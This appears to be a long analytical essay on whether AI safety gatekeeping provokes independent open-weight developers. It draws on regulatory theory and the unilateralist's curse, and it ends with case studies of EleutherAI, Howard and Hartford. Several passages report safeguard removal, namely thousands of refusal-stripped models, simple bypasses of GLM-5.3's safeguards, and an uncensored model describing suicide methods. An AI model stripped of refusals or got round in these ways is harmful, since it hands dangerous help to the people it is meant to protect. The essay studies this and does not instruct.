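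The theory also doesn't easily explain why resistant taxpayers were not measurably more likely to start evading tax. They thought the tax office was unfair, so on a simple reading of Sherman they should have evaded more. Perhaps their bonds explain this, since most resisters still wanted a working tax system. If so, unfairness alone does little harm, and gatekeepers should worry mainly about how they treat people who already feel they owe the safety community nothing.

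### Threatened freedoms

People can also defy a request that involves no blame. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966 that when people believe they are free to do something and somebody threatens that freedom, they feel an urge to restore it. Brehm called this reactance. The simplest way to restore a freedom is to exercise it, and the forbidden option may also start to look more attractive. The urge is stronger when the freedom is important to the person and when the threat is serious. Valerie Braithwaite cites this work to explain dismissive defiance.

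Many developers value the freedom to publish. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), which weighs both the risks and benefits of open release, describes open-sourcing as "a deeply held professional and personal value" for many AI researchers and developers. On r/LocalLLaMA, Lee and colleagues filed 34 items under the theme of censorship, 26 for the view that nobody should censor models and eight for the view that uncensored models portray people more accurately. A request to hold back a model's weights threatens something important to people with these views, however politely a safety researcher phrases it.

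If reactance is the problem, fair treatment will help less than Sherman's theory suggests. A gatekeeper would do better to make clear that the decision is the developer's, for example by saying so when sending test results. The safety community loses nothing by doing this, because the developer already makes the decision.

Grants may also provoke defiance, even though few people resent an offer of money. The criminologist John Braithwaite (2002), in *Rewards and Regulation*, expected rewards from a regulator to cause more reactance than market discipline does. A firm can usually find another customer but not another regulator, so it has more reason to manipulate the regulator or game the rules. By contrast, Nguyen, Lins and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Rewards on Developers' Proactive AI Accountability Behavior*, propose that rewards make AI developers more willing to explain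 and justify their work unprompted, provided the rewards make them feel competent and leave them a choice, and that threats make them less willing. They planned to test this in an experiment with AI developers but had no results to report.

The two views may differ less than they seem, because both depend on whether the reward feels like control. Funding misuse tests that a developer already wanted to run helps the developer. If the funder instead requires the developer never to publish any weights, the money is payment for giving up a freedom, and a developer with other donors can refuse it.

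### Ngo's argument about power

Ngo has made a broader argument that doesn't depend on any particular developer having been insulted or refused. While he worked at OpenAI, he described the safety community as "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that significantly increase its power, whatever its members' motives. His examples included raising a lot of money, seeking influence in governments and companies, recruiting students, and trying to prevent the release of research and model weights. Ngo accepted that getting anything done takes some power. But he thought the safety community sought more than most advocacy groups, because its members judge actions by their results, feel an urgent responsibility for the outcome, and focus on winning over elites.

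Ngo argued that the rest of the world has strong defences against groups that appear to be gathering power. Outsiders look at who would end up in control, because they can't check a group's motives and a selfish group would offer the same noble reasons as a sincere one. His examples of pushback included criticism of withholding models, criticism of billionaire philanthropy, and the growth of an accelerationist movement focused on open-source AI. He feared a loop in which setbacks make safety advocates more worried, so they seek more control and cause more setbacks. He advised working on legitimacy, for instance by informing the public, and caring more about whether decision-makers are competent than about whether they already worry about AI.

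If Ngo is right, a developer may turn against the safety community without ever having dealt with it. A request to delay one small model will seem sinister to a developer who believes the people asking want to decide who may build AI.

The most damaging of the critics' several replies concerned environmentalism, which Ngo had treated as a movement that provoked a backlash. One critic argued that the backlash was largely inevitable, because environmentalists want polluters to pay for the damage they do and nobody likes a new cost. The same may be true of AI. A developer who wants to publish weights has a reason to oppose anyone who would prevent it, however modest and legitimate that person is, so Ngo's examples of pushback fit this explanation as well as his own.

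Another critic doubted that anyone had measured how much power different movements seek, and asked whether the safety community sought more power than the Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation, or the Fabian Society, a British socialist one. Ngo replied that he had said "most" groups, not all, and that movements differ in too many ways for comparing two of them to show much. His reply is fair, but his claim still rests on impression rather than measurement.

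Others objected that people who ask a government to restrict AI don't gain power themselves by doing so. Ngo answered that most proposed rules would make safety specialists the judges of which models to allow. How far this is true depends on the rule, since a fixed limit on computing power that ordinary officials enforce gives specialists much less influence than a requirement to get their approval. Some readers pointed out that Ngo's employer was seeking far more power than its critics were, and he added a disclosure. Some accepted his description but rejected his advice, because they thought the danger too great for any strategy that did not put cautious people in charge.

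In a later essay, *What just happened?* (2026), Ngo complains that the alignment community was too timid. He blames an "extreme fear of publicly criticizing powerful people" for letting AI companies use safety arguments to justify building more capable models, and regrets once voting down a critical post because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. He uses the term "pessimization" for people's tendency to produce the opposite of what they say they want. Together, the two essays recommend trying less hard to control people and criticising the powerful more openly, which is not the same as being nicer. The call for more criticism does not usually cover independent developers working at home, since they are not usually among the powerful.

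*Pessimization is just ordinary failure* replies that activists usually face strong opposition, so they often lose and sometimes make mistakes. Because they were involved, an observer may think they caused an outcome that would have happened without them. Likewise, a developer who makes an angry release after a safety campaign might have made it anyway.

### Persuasion first, sanctions later

Supporters of the first position don't conclude that the safety community should say nothing. Their usual advice comes from the enforcement pyramid, which Ian Ayres, a legal scholar, and John Braithwaite proposed in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). A regulator starts at the base by talking to people and appealing to their sense of responsibility. If that fails, it moves up to warnings, then to penalties, and at the top to drastic measures such as taking away a licence. It moves back down when the other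 side cooperates. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* calls the pyramid arguably the most influential model of regulatory enforcement of recent years.

Regulators seldom know at the start whom they are dealing with, and trying persuasion first helps them find out from how the person responds. Starting with punishment would also antagonise people who would have cooperated if asked. John Braithwaite (2018) later described deterrence as a weak strategy that regulators should try after somewhat less weak ones have failed, partly because threats can provoke defiance.

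But the base of the pyramid depends on the top. John Braithwaite's online summary of the idea, *Responsive regulation*, explains that people have more reason to solve problems cooperatively when they know that the regulator can escalate. He has since qualified this, arguing in *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* (2014) that violence at the top can be counterproductive. He and his colleagues also added a second pyramid, of supports, in which a regulator looks for what people do well and helps them do more of it.

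A safety community that followed this advice would ask questions privately and offer help before it criticised a release publicly, withdrew a grant or asked a hosting site to act. It might also invite developers to make their own promises. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) uses a mathematical model of developers racing to build AI, and finds that punishing everyone who takes risks can leave society worse off. Letting developers choose whether to sign a binding agreement, and punishing only those who break it, gave good results in all the scenarios modelled. This should cause less reactance because signing is a choice, but someone must still be able to punish developers who break the agreement.

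### A contested release in two weeks

Suppose a developer with a large following announces that in two weeks she will publish an open-weight model fine-tuned on virology papers. She says it will help students. Some safety researchers fear it will also help someone make a virus more dangerous, and no law prevents her from publishing the model.

The researchers don't yet know her posture, so they should begin the same way whatever it is. One of them, preferably someone whose work she knows, should write to her privately, explain the worry and ask what tests she has run. What they do next depends on her answer.

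She might write back, angrily and at length, that none of these people complained when a big company released a stronger model last month, and that nobody asked her opinion before calling her model dangerous. These are a resister's complaints, because they concern how the researchers use their influence. If she is right about the company, the researchers should admit it. They should then offer her a conversation with someone who has the authority to drop the request, and offer to test the model within the week at their own expense. They must be willing to accept either result, and if the model is no more useful than a textbook, they must say so as publicly as they raised the alarm. If testing takes longer, they can ask for a short delay. She may still refuse, but in 2019 Connor Leahy gave up his plan to release a copy of GPT-2 after talking to people who objected.

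She might instead ignore the message, or reply that she doesn't follow these debates. If she is disengaged, more argument from the same people won't help, and she has no grievance for them to address. The request should come from someone whose opinion she values, such as a biologist who uses her models or another developer. It should also be narrow, so that she can see what she is still free to do. The researchers might ask her to leave out one small group of papers and say plainly that they don't object to the rest. They should talk about the people the model could hurt rather than the safety community's norms, which mean nothing to her.

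Or she might ask which test the model has to pass, and with what score. A conscientious developer would ask this too, but a game player would then train the model to pass that one test and announce that safety researchers had approved it. The researchers can guard against this by describing the harm they want to prevent and keeping some of their test questions secret. If she is advertising the model as the one safety researchers don't want people to have, public outrage will give her publicity, so the researchers should keep quiet and approach someone with power over the release, such as the site that will host the files.

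If the researchers go to the hosting site on the second day because they mistook her angry reply for trolling, she will conclude that they never meant to listen, and a resister may become dismissive. If they mistake a game player for an aggrieved colleague, they may spend the whole two weeks negotiating and still see the model released on schedule.

### How far the analogy holds

Unlike a tax office, the safety community mostly lacks legal authority, a list of developers and the power to punish them. These differences weaken some parts of the argument and strengthen others.

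When gatekeepers have no legal authority, it is unclear who sets the norms. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) points out that discussions of safe release have no standards body or default convener, and that only about half of researchers in natural language processing think professionals should be responsible for misuse of the systems they release. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) adds that open-source developers may ignore release norms. Gatekeepers can't provoke developers who pay no attention to them, but without a recognized authority, many developers would see even a gentle request as presumptuous.

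The safety community cannot identify most of the developers it would like to influence until they announce a plan or publish a model. If announcing a plan attracts condemnation, other developers may learn to publish without warning. Gatekeeping would then have done harm that nobody could observe, because there would be no record of the plans developers chose not to announce.

The lack of sanctions is the most serious problem for the pyramid. Nursing-home inspectors could try persuasion first because they could impose a penalty on their next visit. A developer publishes a given set of weights only once, and the safety community has little to threaten her with beforehand. John Braithwaite saw a similar problem in poor countries, where regulators struggle to get tough with powerful corporations, and he proposed that a weak regulator escalate by bringing in other organisations. Safety researchers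 could likewise turn to hosting sites, cloud-computing companies and legislators. This would make them less like a tax office and more like the public-interest groups that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted to give a formal role in regulation. To a suspicious developer, it would also look very much like the power-seeking that Ngo described.

No published study has measured motivational postures among AI developers, so the mapping from taxpayers to developers remains a conjecture. The closest work, *Policy or Community?* (2026), reports interviews with 19 people who modify and publish open models, with a focus on image generators, about how they respond to the safety policies of the sites that host their work. Those sites can take a model down, which safety researchers can't do, and 19 interviews can't establish how common any attitude is. Widder and colleagues also warn that measures designed around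 private companies may not suit open-source projects, which is a reason for caution about lessons from nursing homes too. A funder could produce better evidence fairly cheaply by surveying applicants before announcing its grants and again a year later, then comparing those who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost.

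## The case that gatekeeping is worth its cost

A funder can accept that refusals provoke some developers and still refuse to fund a dangerous project. Funding it would bring the danger closer, and staying on good terms with the developer wouldn't undo that. Defenders of gatekeeping therefore only have to show that it prevents more harm than the resulting resentment causes.

### Money, praise and the price of breaking a norm

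The simplest argument for gatekeeping is that even if it only delays a project, defenders can use the time. A developer with a grant for computing power might finish in a month what would otherwise take a year on borrowed hardware. In spring 2026 Anthropic gave only trusted defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws by itself. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before a comparable open-weight model appeared a few months later. The researchers work for Anthropic, so they are judging their employer's decision, and a company that holds back its own model has far more control than a funder who turns down an applicant. But the episode suggests that a delay of even a few months can help defenders.

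Praise can speed work up too, by helping a project recruit. Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, complained that 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, was listing jobs at AI companies as "handpicked" for people who want to do good. Ellen argued that this helped the companies grow commercially and indirectly supported research into more capable AI. 80,000 Hours replied that these jobs, even some outside safety, can be the best step for some of its readers. A commenter added that if a worried person turns the job down, somebody less worried will take it. Ellen had already answered a similar point by asking what would happen if a whole community, rather than one person, withdrew its endorsement. The same disagreement arises over grants. One refusal has little effect on a developer with other donors, and the most effect on one whose only likely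 backers are in the safety field.

Supporters of gatekeeping also say that there needs to be a penalty for breaking a norm. A developer who holds back a model gives up downloads, reputation and perhaps a job offer. If another developer publishes a similar model and later gets the same grants and invitations, the careful one has given these up for nothing and has less reason to do so again. Refusing approval to the second developer partly offsets the careful developer's disadvantage. Australian taxpayers who perceived more deterrence later evaded less tax, although a safety funder can't fine people as a tax office can.

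Softening towards provocateurs can also encourage more threats. Suppose a developer threatens to publish a dangerous model, and worried researchers respond by offering a grant. Other developers learn that threats can bring in money. The grant also buys little safety, because the developer can keep a copy of the weights and make the same threat next year. So a supporter of gatekeeping might refuse to soften even when softening would work on that developer. This is a good reason not to give money, jobs or status in return for a threat, but it doesn't justify ignoring complaints. A funder that apologises for a rude rejection letter hasn't rewarded provocation, unless the applicant had first threatened to do something dangerous.

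### The argument over stigma

The dispute over how hostile to be toward AI developers has mostly concerned the large companies. Those who want more hostility compare AI companies to oil companies. Climate activists don't usually found oil companies, invest in them or congratulate their friends on joining one, but people worried about AI have done all these things with AI companies, including DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The critics argue that these people have been speeding up what they fear, and that they should stop treating the work as admirable and press governments to slow it down.

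Their opponents answer that shame mostly affects the companies that care most about safety, and that if those companies slow down, others that care less will take the lead. They add that the safety community might lose its access to the newest models and its good reputation among students, academics and open-source programmers, who are mostly neutral or friendly. The argument about taking the lead applies only partly to independent developers, because a careful hobbyist who holds back a model doesn't make a careless hobbyist's model any stronger. But independent developers are among the people the safety community would alienate, so the argument about reputation applies fully.

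The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller favours stigma. In *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023), he predicted that talented people would leave a disgraced field for other well-paid work in computing. Investors would avoid it, and so would suppliers of chips, cloud computing, office space and legal services. Laws would become easier to pass, as they did once the public had turned against human cloning in the 1990s.

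Two years later, Miller (2025) recommended moral stigma in *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people*. He argued that nobody will believe an industry endangers everyone's children if the people who say so stay friendly with its staff. He wanted those staff denounced and ostracised first, and then offered "a path towards redemption", for example by blowing the whistle on their employers. One critic replied that it is fine to call someone's work evil, but that calling the person evil closes off communication and gradual change. Miller agreed that it did, but said that a decade of open communication had not worked, and that the time to polarise people was while the safety community still had some influence.

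An alignment researcher at OpenAI, one of the people Miller wanted to shame, doubted that the tactic would work and said the discussion did not make him want to talk to the tactic's supporters. He objected mainly to another commenter's comparison with Nazis, so his reaction doesn't show how he would have responded to milder disapproval. In *Agrippa's Shortform*, agrippa asked whether ostracism can work when the safety community is much smaller than the community building AI.

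Miller's own account also suggests that independent developers may be hard to shame. He observed that researchers in fields with a long history of stigma, such as behaviour genetics, have become unusually disagreeable and self-sufficient, because people who mind disapproval don't stay. He thought AI researchers would be easier to shame because they are used to high status. But an independent developer who makes uncensored models for an admiring forum seems closer to the behaviour geneticist, with no investors to frighten off and little prestige to lose. A cloud-computing company or a hosting site could still refuse its services.

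### The unilateralist's curse

A better argument for norms doesn't require anybody to be wicked, or even selfish. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who each want to do good and can each do something that affects everyone without the others' consent. Each of them estimates, with some error, whether it would be beneficial. If it would be harmful, most of them will probably see that, but it will happen anyway if just one of them overestimates its value enough, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate. For example, many people could have released wild rabbits in Australia in the mid-nineteenth century, and it was enough that one of them, Thomas Austin, thought in 1859 that a few could do little harm.

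Suppose *N* developers could each release a harmful model, and each has a probability *p* of wrongly deciding to. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them hold back is (1 − *p*)^*N*, and the chance that at least one releases is

P = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If 20 developers each have a 5 per cent chance of releasing, the chance that all hold back is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent, so the chance of at least one release is about 64 per cent. The last column of the table shows the result if one developer's chance rises to 50 per cent, perhaps because somebody has provoked them, while the other 19 stay at 5 per cent.

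| Chance that each developer releases | Chance that at least one of 20 does | The same, if one of the 20 has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 59% |
| 5% | 64% | 81% |
| 10% | 88% | 93% |

On these figures, gatekeepers would reduce the chance of a release far more through a norm that makes almost everybody slightly more careful than by stopping one person. A norm that cut each developer's chance from 5 per cent to 1 per cent would cut the overall chance from 64 per cent to 18 per cent. Persuading one developer to give up entirely, without affecting the others, would cut it only to 62 per cent.

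On the same figures, a backlash could cancel the benefit of gatekeeping. If the campaign that brought 19 developers down to 1 per cent also provoked the twentieth, raising that developer's chance of releasing to 50 per cent, the chance of at least one release would be 59 per cent and nearly all the benefit would be lost. At 57 per cent, all of it would be lost. If two developers were provoked, 34 per cent each would be enough. A supporter of gatekeeping therefore has to care about how the angriest developer reacts, even if the other 19 respond as hoped.

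Real developers don't decide independently, because they read the same forums and copy each other. This lowers the chance of a release for any given *p*. If all 20 always decided alike, the chance would be only 5 per cent. But one developer's anger could also spread to several others in the same way.

### Deferring to other people's judgement

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several ways to avoid the unilateralist's curse. People can share their information and talk until they agree, but often they can't find each other, or they still disagree afterwards. Each person can also allow for the curse. Before releasing a model, a developer would ask what it would mean if everyone else who could have released it had decided not to. In one of their worked examples, where people's estimates vary as much as the true values do, a person in a group of two should act only if the estimated benefit is at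 least 0.54 standard deviations above zero. In a group of four, the threshold rises to one standard deviation.

Few people can do that calculation for a real decision, so "The Unilateralist's Curse" also proposes a norm of deferring to the group, with the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought." A developer could still believe a model was harmless, and say so publicly, while accepting a majority vote against releasing it. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They resumed after a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on guidelines in February 1975. Independent developers have no such conference or list of members. For people who can't hold a vote, the paper suggests imagining one and following the likely result.

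They acknowledge that deciding who should have a vote is hard. If only people capable of the act can vote, the vote excludes anyone who thought the act such a bad idea that they never acquired the ability. A vote among developers who already had a dangerous model would be skewed in the same way.

Funders are also subject to the curse, because a developer needs only one of them to say yes. If ten funders each had a 10 per cent chance of mistaking a dangerous project for a safe one, the chance that at least one would pay for it would be 65 per cent. Cautious funders could reduce this risk by comparing notes before making grants, though that would look like a blacklist to an applicant they all turned down.

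The most serious objection to a norm of conformity is that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries would have stopped them. Bostrom and colleagues mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, although most officials with access to them would presumably have voted against it. They accept that universal conformity might not have made history better, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses that concession against them. But Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that people may remember the mavericks who were right and forget the others. They add that past societies often discouraged independent action too strongly for other reasons, whereas modern science rewards originality. With open weights, a developer who wrongly holds back a model can still publish it next month, but can't take it back once it is published.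 This favours some deference, though only for models that could do serious harm.

### Punishing only broken promises

Penalties for taking risks can also do harm, if the risks were worth taking. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* examines this with a model of two developers racing for a large prize. Each takes safety precautions either in every round or in none. Precautions take time and money, so a careless developer works *s* times as fast as a careful one and beats it to the prize. But with probability *r*, a disaster then wipes out everything the careless developer has gained.

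In the model, two careless developers reach the prize *s* times as fast as two careful ones but lose it to a disaster with probability *r*, so they do better whenever *s*(1 − *r*) is greater than 1. If carelessness makes development 1.5 times as fast, this holds for any risk below 33 per cent. Above that, both would gain if both were careful, but each is still tempted to cut corners to beat the other. Developers tend to copy whoever is doing well, so carelessness keeps spreading until the risk reaches 78 per cent, when careful developers start to do better than careless ones. Outside pressure is therefore useful only when the risk is between 33 and 78 per cent.

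In the model, punishing another developer slows them down, but also slows the punisher somewhat. If developers can punish any carelessness, and doing so slows the target a lot and the punisher only a little, they suppress carelessness even when the risk is below 33 per cent and both would have gained from going faster. The proposed alternative is to let the two developers promise each other beforehand to take precautions, and to punish only those who break the promise. Developers who openly refuse to promise are not punished. At low risk, these open refusers come to dominate, which is better for the group. In much of the middle range, developers who promise, keep their word and punish cheats dominate instead. The results are similar when an outside institution does the punishing. But if punishing slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers make promises and break them.

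The results depend on the assumptions that only two developers race at a time, the race is short, and the final prize is far larger than any income along the way. More importantly, they assume that a disaster hurts only the careless developer, whereas the safety community worries mostly about harm to everybody else. If a disaster also harmed outsiders by as much as the prize was worth, the 33 per cent threshold would fall to about 17 per cent. Greater outside harm would lower it further, so the warning about over-regulation is weakest for the most dangerous models.

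The model also relies on a threat that safety researchers can't use. If one side refuses to make a promise, developers who were willing to make one stop taking precautions, which makes refusing less attractive. Safety researchers are unlikely to publish dangerous models because someone else refused to sign an agreement. But a funder could still use the idea of punishing grantees only for broken promises, and not for their opinions about openness. It could ask each grantee to state, before starting work, which test results would stop a release, and end the grant if the grantee published despite those results.

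### How much harm independent developers can do

Gatekeeping independent developers is worthwhile only if they can do enough harm to matter. Independent developers do not make the strongest open-weight models. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) gives a timeline of key releases, all from companies, that runs from Meta's LLaMA in February 2023 to GLM-5.3, published by the Chinese company Zhipu AI in August 2026. It lists EleutherAI separately, among organisations that publish their training data and code as well as their weights.

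The companies' open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's own service. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by looking up how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

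Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones vary with the test. *How far behind are open models?* puts the gap at four to six months on benchmarks whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones, which are harder for developers to prepare for. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 comparison for the research group Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3 scored highest among open-weight models. The UK's AI Security Institute had estimated a gap of four to seven months in July, and its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the gap has broadly held since. This delay gives defenders some warning of which capabilities will soon be available without a closed model's protections. Independent developers have almost no control over its length, because companies decide when to publish.

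A published model can be dangerous before anyone modifies it. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that, in controlled experiments, GLM-5.3 could use published security fixes for the Firefox browser to work out attacks on people who had not yet received the fixes. The computing cost about $1,000. Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. Anthropic has an interest in this finding because it competes with Zhipu, but if the finding is even roughly right, a criminal hardly needs an independent developer's help to misuse GLM-5.3.

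Independent developers matter more when a company has built safeguards that work, because they can publish versions of its models without those safeguards. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by one popular method so that they no longer refuse requests, up from about 600 in 2024. The altered models need not be weak. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip trail the best models by a year or less.

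The evidence that people have used altered models to do harm is still anecdotal. NPR's examples include someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an uncensored model to research a bombing. Another is a member of a cybercrime forum who wanted help with scam calls and got a recommendation for a tool that removes refusals. Law-enforcement and security researchers have legitimate uses for these models, such as simulating attacks. Because people run the models on their own machines, nobody can count the harmful requests, let alone the crimes that would not have happened without them.

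The developer of that tool, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told NPR that a "very small set of entities" decides what AI may say, and that he is working to keep his tool available even if the hosting sites remove altered models. Condemning him now would probably achieve little, since the tool is already public and thousands of altered models exist. The unilateralist's curse implies that gatekeeping is most useful before the first release of something new, such as a strong model fine-tuned on dangerous biology. Once one developer has released it, persuading the other 19 to hold back prevents much less harm.

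## The case that developers act for their own reasons

On the third view of gatekeeping, developers publish out of principle or self-interest, though they may well be angry with the safety community. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann might have built his tool even if no safety researcher had ever criticised anybody, although his complaint about the few entities that decide what AI may say sounds like defiance. If this view is right, an apology from a gatekeeper would make developers' replies friendlier but would not change what they release.

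### EleutherAI's reasons for releasing models

In EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model*, the volunteers who were trying to copy GPT-3 called AI safety one of the most important problems to work on, if not the most important. They thought releasing the copy would help with it, for three reasons.

The first was that some safety research requires access to the model itself. Researchers studying how a model produces its answers have to examine its parameters, which a company's website doesn't let them do, and some abilities appear only in large models. GPT-3 already existed and had caused no catastrophe, so the volunteers thought researchers could safely study models of that size before anybody built a truly dangerous one.

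Their second reason was that OpenAI had done more than 99 per cent of the damage by publishing its GPT-3 paper, which showed how simple such a model was to build. OpenAI had estimated that it was at most six months ahead of its imitators. The volunteers also believed that the most dangerous 1 per cent of bad actors would do more than 99 per cent of the harm, and that trying to keep the technology from them was futile. Finally, they argued that withholding language models wouldn't protect the public from disinformation, which troll farms already spread cheaply. They compared language models to Photoshop, which had not been banned even though it made pictures easy to fake.

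The second argument uses percentages that nobody had measured, and it doesn't cover a small-time fraudster who could use a free model but couldn't train one. The first argument is stronger, but it shows only that researchers need access, which a company could give them without publishing the weights.

The volunteers promised not to release a model with a quadrillion parameters, more than 5,000 times as many as GPT-3, because nobody could know what it might do. They gave up nothing by promising this, since they couldn't have built such a model. But if they had been publishing models to annoy cautious people, they would hardly have ruled out the most alarming one.

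EleutherAI's later work also suggests that it meant what it said. As other organisations began to publish large models, the group shifted its effort from releasing models towards studying them. This makes sense for a group that wanted researchers to have access to large models, since they now had it. EleutherAI now develops safeguards that keep working after someone fine-tunes an open-weight model.

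### Biderman's statement to the Senate

In late 2023 Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director, made a similar case to the AI Insight Forum, a series of meetings at which US senators heard from companies and outside experts. In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, she pointed out that anyone can inspect the training data of EleutherAI's models. Writers can find out whether their work is in it, and researchers can check whether a model has produced something new or repeated its training data. Neither group can do this with companies' closed models. She added that companies regularly suspend the accounts of researchers who test their models' limits, and that commercial safety filters are "much better at making models look safe than actually be safe".

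Biderman's main example of the harm secrecy does was Minerva, a mathematics model that Google developed in 2022 and did not let mathematicians use. Google and several academics then built another model on top of it, and the academics lost access when the project ended. When she told a workshop that EleutherAI was reproducing Minerva, a dozen academics came up afterwards to thank her.

Biderman called AI safety "a real and pressing issue", and she criticised companies rather than complaining about rude safety researchers. But she also urged the senators to pay for more open AI research, warned that France and China were investing heavily in it, and described EleutherAI as the only American non-profit with expertise in training very large language models. Even if she believed every word, the funding she asked for would help her own organisation, so her statement isn't enough to separate principle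 from self-interest.

Biderman also told the senators that EleutherAI's founders started the group because they thought withholding models like GPT-3 stifled research. In one sense, then, gatekeeping did cause their releases. But they objected to the effect of OpenAI's decision on research, and a more tactful announcement could not have removed that objection.

### Howard on openness and power

Jeremy Howard also objected to gatekeeping on principle, and his writing shows how his views developed over four years. He explains in *What on earth is going on with AI?* that he and his wife Rachel used their own money to start fast.ai, which offers free courses and software, because they wanted a wide variety of people to understand and use AI. They took no grants because they wanted to stay independent, so a safety funder had no grant to withhold from him.

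In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 and said it would not publish the full model. Many academics dismissed this as a publicity stunt, but Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, took the risk of misuse seriously. He had helped develop some of the methods behind such models and had been warning about that risk. He estimated that another organisation could copy GPT-2 for about $100,000, and would probably need at least a couple of months. He welcomed that delay because it gave people time to prepare, much as security researchers warn of a flaw before they publish the details.

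Howard thought the most likely attacker was a foreign government, which could easily afford $100,000, while small organisations could not. He also thought the public would need the same tools to detect and answer disinformation. He wrote "Frankly, I don't know" about whether OpenAI should release the model.

By 2023 Howard was much more certain. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023), published that May, argued that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. Then a group of researchers, many with ties to OpenAI or Google, published a white paper that proposed safety standards for the most capable models and ways to enforce them, including licences. Howard (2023) replied in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that these measures could make things much worse.

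Howard argued that a general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, in that nobody can guarantee that people won't do harm with it. He concluded that a regulator who insists on safe models must allow the public only a restricted service, not the models themselves. The companies' own staff would still have full access. If AI became extremely powerful, this would give them an enormous advantage over everyone else, including governments. Outsiders would then train their own models, if they were rich enough, or steal the companies' models through bribery and blackmail. Howard wanted governments to regulate uses instead, for example by holding people liable for the harm they do and requiring them to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure.

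Howard also claimed that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. This is a poor defence of open weights, because a developer who publishes them can't choose who uses them, and liability won't deter a user nobody can trace. His worry about power is harder to answer, although whoever owned the most chips to run open weights on would still have an advantage.

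Howard was undecided in 2019 and opposed in 2023, but he was answering different questions. In 2019 OpenAI had been withholding its own model, whereas the white paper proposed to control what everybody else could build. A supporter of the first position might say that the push for licences turned him into an opponent, but his two main concerns, that small organisations would be shut out and that the public needs the same tools as its attackers, were already in the 2019 post. The white paper had briefly acknowledged the danger of concentrating power, and a longer discussion might have made his reply less fierce, but it would not have made licences acceptable to him.

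### Hartford's uncensored models

Eric Hartford, a software engineer, is a harder case, because he published models that many people found offensive and met hostility for it. Thompson (2023) reported in the *New York Times* article *Uncensored Chatbots Provoke a Fracas Over Free Speech* that Microsoft laid Hartford off in 2022. He was dazzled by ChatGPT but grew frustrated when it refused to answer some of his questions on ethical grounds. In May 2023 he released an uncensored version of WizardLM, an open chat model that other developers had built on Meta's LLaMA.

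Hartford, in *Uncensored Models*, accepted that a public chatbot should refuse to explain how to make bombs, but gave four reasons why uncensored models should exist as well:

1. American popular culture isn't the only culture, and every group, whether Democrats, Republicans, Christians or Muslims, deserves a model that suits it.
2. Refusals get in the way of legitimate uses, such as writing a novel with evil characters, erotic role-play and plain curiosity.
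3. A person's own computer should do what its owner wants, as a toaster or a car does.
4. People who want to give a model their own values need to start from one that doesn't already have OpenAI's.

The first and fourth reasons support letting people choose their safeguards, but anyone can download a model without safeguards and add none. The second is the most convincing, because much of what the filters blocked was harmless. Thompson quotes Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, as saying that such chatbots "can and will say anything if left to their own devices". In the newspaper's tests, Hartford's model would not explain how to build a bomb but offered several ways of harming people. 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds 'Uncensored' AI* reports that a later model, Dolphin, first gave a hotline number but described methods of suicide when the reporter insisted.

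Hartford told Thompson that nobody could stop uncensored models, just as nobody could have stopped the printing press or the car, though people might have delayed those inventions by "another decade or two". Many people in the safety community would consider a delay that long a great success.

Whether hostility drove Hartford to publish depends on the order of events, which his blog and the discussion pages on Hugging Face largely establish.

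| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 March | Hartford writes that he is "digging into Machine Learning" |
| 29 March | He wants to find the most powerful AI he can customise on his new graphics card |
| By 8 May | The first uncensored WizardLM model is public, and a user has filed a complaint about it |
| 12 May | He makes the last update to a larger version |
| 15 May | He publishes his reasons, with links to four uncensored models |
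| 17 May | He complains about his opponents' "shrill demagoguery" |

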